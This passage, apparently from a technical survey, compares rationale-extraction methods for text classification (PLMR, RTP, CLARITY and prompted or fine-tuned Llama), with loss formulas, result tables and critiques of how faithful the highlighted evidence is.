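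2. A small network decides which tokens to keep, using Gumbel-softmax gates.
3. The program multiplies these gates by those from the previous stage, so a removed token can't return.
4. It multiplies the tokens' vectors by the resulting mask and passes them on.

The target share of text to keep falls in equal steps. If the final rationale should cover 10% of the text, the first stage might keep 55% and the second 10%. Removing words early is meant to stop them from influencing which of the remaining words are selected.

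The training loss has four parts:

loss = L_rationale + L_full + λ · h(L_rationale − L_full) + length and switch penalties

L_rationale is the prediction loss with the selected words, L_full is the loss with the full text, and h is an increasing function. The third part should encourage the selected words to predict the label at least as well as the full text does. Yuan and Yu suggest h(x) = x or h(x) = aˣ, and set λ to 1 in their main experiments. With h(x) = x, the full-text loss then cancels out:

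L_rationale + L_full + L_rationale − L_full = 2 · L_rationale

In that case, the full text would have no effect on training. With λ above 1, training would reward poor predictions from the full text. The exponential version doesn't cancel this way, but Yuan and Yu don't specify which version they used.

On the short beer reviews, with 10% of the words selected, all with BERT, the F1 scores were:

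| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| FR | 31.8 | 39.5 | 33.7 |
| CR | 39.0 | 49.1 | 38.1 |
| PLMR without the full-text terms | 55.0 | 59.5 | 47.1 |
| PLMR | 56.8 | 64.0 | 50.2 |

Most of the improvement remains without the full-text terms, so it must come mainly from how PLMR selects words. The original method's score of 25.2 on appearance differs from the 20.0 in Liu and colleagues' table, although both papers give the CR paper as their source. Scores from the two tables therefore shouldn't be combined.

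PLMR also outperformed MCD (2023), the strongest GRU method in the comparison. On reviews of ordinary length, its F1 scores for the three aspects were 70.0, 69.2 and 56.6, against MCD's 63.9, 65.8 and 53.1. PLMR selected slightly more words, which can raise F1 at this length. But when both methods selected about 20% of the words, PLMR selected slightly fewer and still led on appearance, 89.0 to 82.3. These beer reviews keep the original correlations between aspects, which made the task harder than on Lei and colleagues' filtered data.

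Yuan and Yu tested their explanation, that later layers make tokens too similar, by changing how the layers were split between selector and predictor. Overlap was highest when the selector had seven layers and lower when it had fewer or more. This fits their explanation, but adding a layer to the selector also removes one from the predictor, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Network size made little difference. On appearance, with about 20% selected, six pretrained networks scored between 87.5 and 89.3, and the large versions were neither consistently better nor worse than the base versions.

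PLMR's guarantee of faithfulness is less certain than its overlap scores. One of Yuan and Yu's formulas multiplies the original text by the mask before the predictor receives it, which would remove the unselected words. But the pruning formula applies the mask to vectors in which several attention layers have already mixed information from different words. If the predictor continues from these vectors, as the division of one network into earlier and later layers suggests, removed words can still affect its output. Changing a removed word while holding the mask fixed would settle the question, because the prediction should not change if the guarantee holds.

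### One network for the label and the mask

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, remove the restriction on the predictor's input. Their model, RTP, classifies the full text and computes a mask for every class in the same pass. For the beer review, the "positive" mask might highlight "lovely amber colour" and the "negative" mask "flat and stale".

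The mask formula comes from their earlier post-hoc method, MaRC, and is designed to produce phrases. For each word i, the network outputs a weight wᵢ and a width σᵢ. The mask value of word j is

mⱼ = sigmoid(Σ wᵢ · exp(−d(i, j)² / σᵢ))

where d(i, j) is the distance between the two words. Suppose that in "flat and stale" the weights are 3, −1 and 3, and every width is 3. Ignoring the rest of the review, "and" would have a mask value of 0.27 on its own, but its neighbours raise it to 0.96. This is slightly higher than the value for "flat". The formula produces readable phrases, but it can rank a filler word as high as the words that express the complaint.

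Training then uses the mask to make two altered texts. In one, each word vector moves towards the vector of an empty padding token as its mask value falls. In the other, it moves towards the padding token as its mask value rises. The same network classifies both versions. For a text with one true label, the loss is, apart from fixed weights,

−log M(label | full text) − log M(label | highlighted words) + max(0, M(label | other words) − α) + penalties

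M is the probability the network assigns to the label, and α is a small allowance. If α is 0.2 and the other words still give "negative" a probability of 0.6, the third term is 0.4. The penalties limit the size of the mask and encourage wide spans.

The program holds the network's weights fixed while it evaluates the altered texts, so the loss can only improve the masks and can't directly teach the classifier to recognise a code in them. The mask values vary smoothly, so training needs no random gates or REINFORCE. Because the classifier always receives the full text, the highlight can't lower its accuracy by withholding evidence, but it is also only an estimate of what the classifier used, as with LIME.

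Brinner and Zarrieß tested RTP with BERT-base on film reviews, and with PubMedBERT, a version trained on biomedical text, on scientific abstracts. These are the results for the film reviews. Shapley sampling, a post-hoc method, averages the effect of each word over many random orders of adding the words:

| Method | Prediction F1 | Overlap with people | Sufficiency gap | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
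| Original method | 0.930 | 0.508 | −0.024 | 0.210 |
| With complement predictor | 0.955 | 0.465 | 0.003 | 0.354 |
| LIME | 0.965 | 0.369 | 0.005 | 0.603 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.965 | 0.426 | −0.029 | 0.827 |
| RTP | 0.975 | 0.544 | −0.029 | 0.851 |

The abstracts come from INAS, a collection of 954 papers on invasive species, labelled with the hypotheses they address. An abstract can address more than one hypothesis, so separate masks for each class are useful. On INAS, RTP's overlap with human rationales was 0.416, against 0.270 for the original method and 0.320 for Shapley sampling. RTP had the highest comprehensiveness, 0.697, but its sufficiency gap of 0.088 was larger than that of several other methods. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute the larger gap to RTP's preference for long phrases, since a few strongly indicative words scattered over the text are often enough to predict the label.

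Like UNIREX, RTP is trained for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which partly explains its good scores on them. The comparison with LIME and Shapley sampling also involves two different classifiers, because these post-hoc methods explain an ordinary classifier rather than RTP's. Applying Shapley sampling to the RTP classifier would test the highlights more fairly.

Human annotations also had a small role in producing the overlap scores. Brinner and Zarrieß trained RTP without human highlights, but chose the final version by comparing its masks with annotated validation texts after each round of training. Lei and colleagues had chosen theirs without using annotations.

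The results also give little evidence about whether the "positive" mask would explain why RTP wrongly labelled a negative review positive. Training rewards a class's mask for including informative words only on texts that belong to that class. On other texts, only the penalties apply. The faithfulness scores likewise use the probability of the correct class.

### CLARITY: from words to numbered concepts

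Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability*, add a concept layer between the selected words and the label, because the words alone don't show what information the model extracted from them. Their model, CLARITY, averages the vectors of the selected words and converts the average into concept scores between 0 and 1. A classifier then predicts the label from these scores. The loss penalises scattered selections, selections far from a target length, too many active concepts, and concepts that duplicate one another.

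The concepts have numbers instead of names because the network learns them without human definitions. Concept 12 scored 0.87 to 0.88 for comments on a restaurant's food, service, atmosphere and noise. Bailleux and colleagues interpret this concept as general sentiment. A user can set a concept's score to 0 or 1 and see how the prediction changes.

With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, CLARITY stayed within 0.6 percentage points of ordinary BERT-base on all five sentiment and topic datasets. But its ten most active concepts were always active together, in the same 20 examples. Changing any one of them had almost no effect on the prediction in four of five test cases. In the fifth, the probability of "positive" was near zero whichever concept Bailleux and colleagues changed. They acknowledge that the concepts seem to act as a group, which makes each one hard to interpret.

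CLARITY also applies its gate mask after DistilBERT has processed the full text, so the selected vectors can contain information about the unselected words. An optional connection also passes the classifier a summary vector of the whole text, bypassing both the mask and the concepts.

Bailleux and colleagues measured how often the selected words alone gave the same label as the full text, which they call faithfulness. They also measured stability, based on how often a text's rationale changed by more than 30% of its tokens between rounds of training:

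| Network | Accuracy compared with BERT-base | Same label from selected words | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −1.2 points | 88% | 0.82 |
| BERT-base | – | 92% | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa-base | +1.1 points | 91% | 0.71 |
| BERT-large | +2.1 points | 89% | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa-large | +2.3 points | 87% | 0.58 |

The label changed in 8% to 13% of cases when the unselected words were actually removed, whereas the middle column would be 100% by design if the predictor had only ever received the selected words. Bailleux and colleagues examined these label changes and found that 42% involved context that the rationale didn't state, and 31% involved missing modifiers, such as a "not" before an adjective.

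The more accurate networks had less stable rationales. A stability of 0.58 means the average rationale changed substantially in 42% of the training rounds. The score doesn't measure whether two finished models agree or whether a small edit changes the rationale. The results cover five networks with 66 to 355 million parameters, so they don't show whether the trend continues in much larger language models.

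### Asking a language model to quote its evidence

A language model can label a review and quote the supporting words without any gates. Liu and colleagues compared this approach with A2I, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters. In one version, the prompt contained a positive and a negative example with their rationales. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on labels but not on rationales. The A2I models used GRUs and selected about 10% of the words. The table gives the overlap with human rationales (F1):

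| Aspect | Llama, two examples | Llama, fine-tuned | FR + A2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 15.7 | 60.2 | 57.7 |
| Beer, smell | 20.6 | 59.8 | 66.9 |
| Beer, palate | 16.4 | 50.4 | 62.6 |
| Hotel, location | 51.6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |
| Hotel, service | 48.3 | 53.3 | 47.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 41.1 | 39.9 | 39.4 |

The small trained selector has the highest score on three aspects, and one of the Llama versions has the highest on the other three. Liu and colleagues didn't set a length for Llama's quotations, so the comparison depends on how much each model selects. FR with A2I reached 82.7 on appearance when it selected 20% of the words, but the fine-tuned Llama's precision and recall on that aspect suggest that it quoted only about 10%, so the 57.7 in the table is the fairer comparison.

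The prompted version did poorly on the beer reviews, partly because it didn't always keep to the aspect it was asked about. In one published example, Llama was asked to judge a beer's appearance but quoted phrases such as "nice bitter dry aftertaste". Some answers also mixed quotations with commentary, so Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to extract the quoted words. These results apply only to this model and these prompts. A clearer prompt might have improved them, and a stronger model could do much better.

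The comparison measures only agreement with people, so it doesn't show whether Llama relied on the words it quoted. On two hotel aspects, about half of the fine-tuned model's answers didn't include a clear label, so there was no stated prediction for the quotation to explain. Liu and colleagues left Llama's accuracy out of the comparison because of these answers.

Llama still processes the whole beer review when asked for a quotation, so it could answer "negative" because of the word "but" and quote "flat and stale" because people usually give such reasons. In Puli and colleagues' test, Llama 3 often left out a sentence that determined the right answer. A gate on the predictor's word vectors prevents one form of this problem, because the predictor doesn't receive the removed words.

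A program could impose the same restriction on a language model by starting a new run with only the quotation and using that run's label as the prediction. This label would depend only on the quoted words. But the first run would still have the full review as input, so the model could settle on a label and choose a quotation to support it, as a dominant selector does. To test the quotation's comprehensiveness, the program could instead delete it from the review and ask the model for the label again.

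Trained selectors are much smaller than large language models but can be less accurate. In Bailleux and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 with ten examples in its prompt was 0.2 points more accurate than CLARITY with DistilBERT at sorting encyclopedia entries by topic, and 5.4 points more accurate on restaurant reviews. Liu and colleagues suggest training a small selector first, then fine-tuning a language model on the words it keeps. They expect this to remove harmful or irrelevant text from the training data but didn't test it. Any code or misleading correlation in the selector's choices would then enter the language model's training data.
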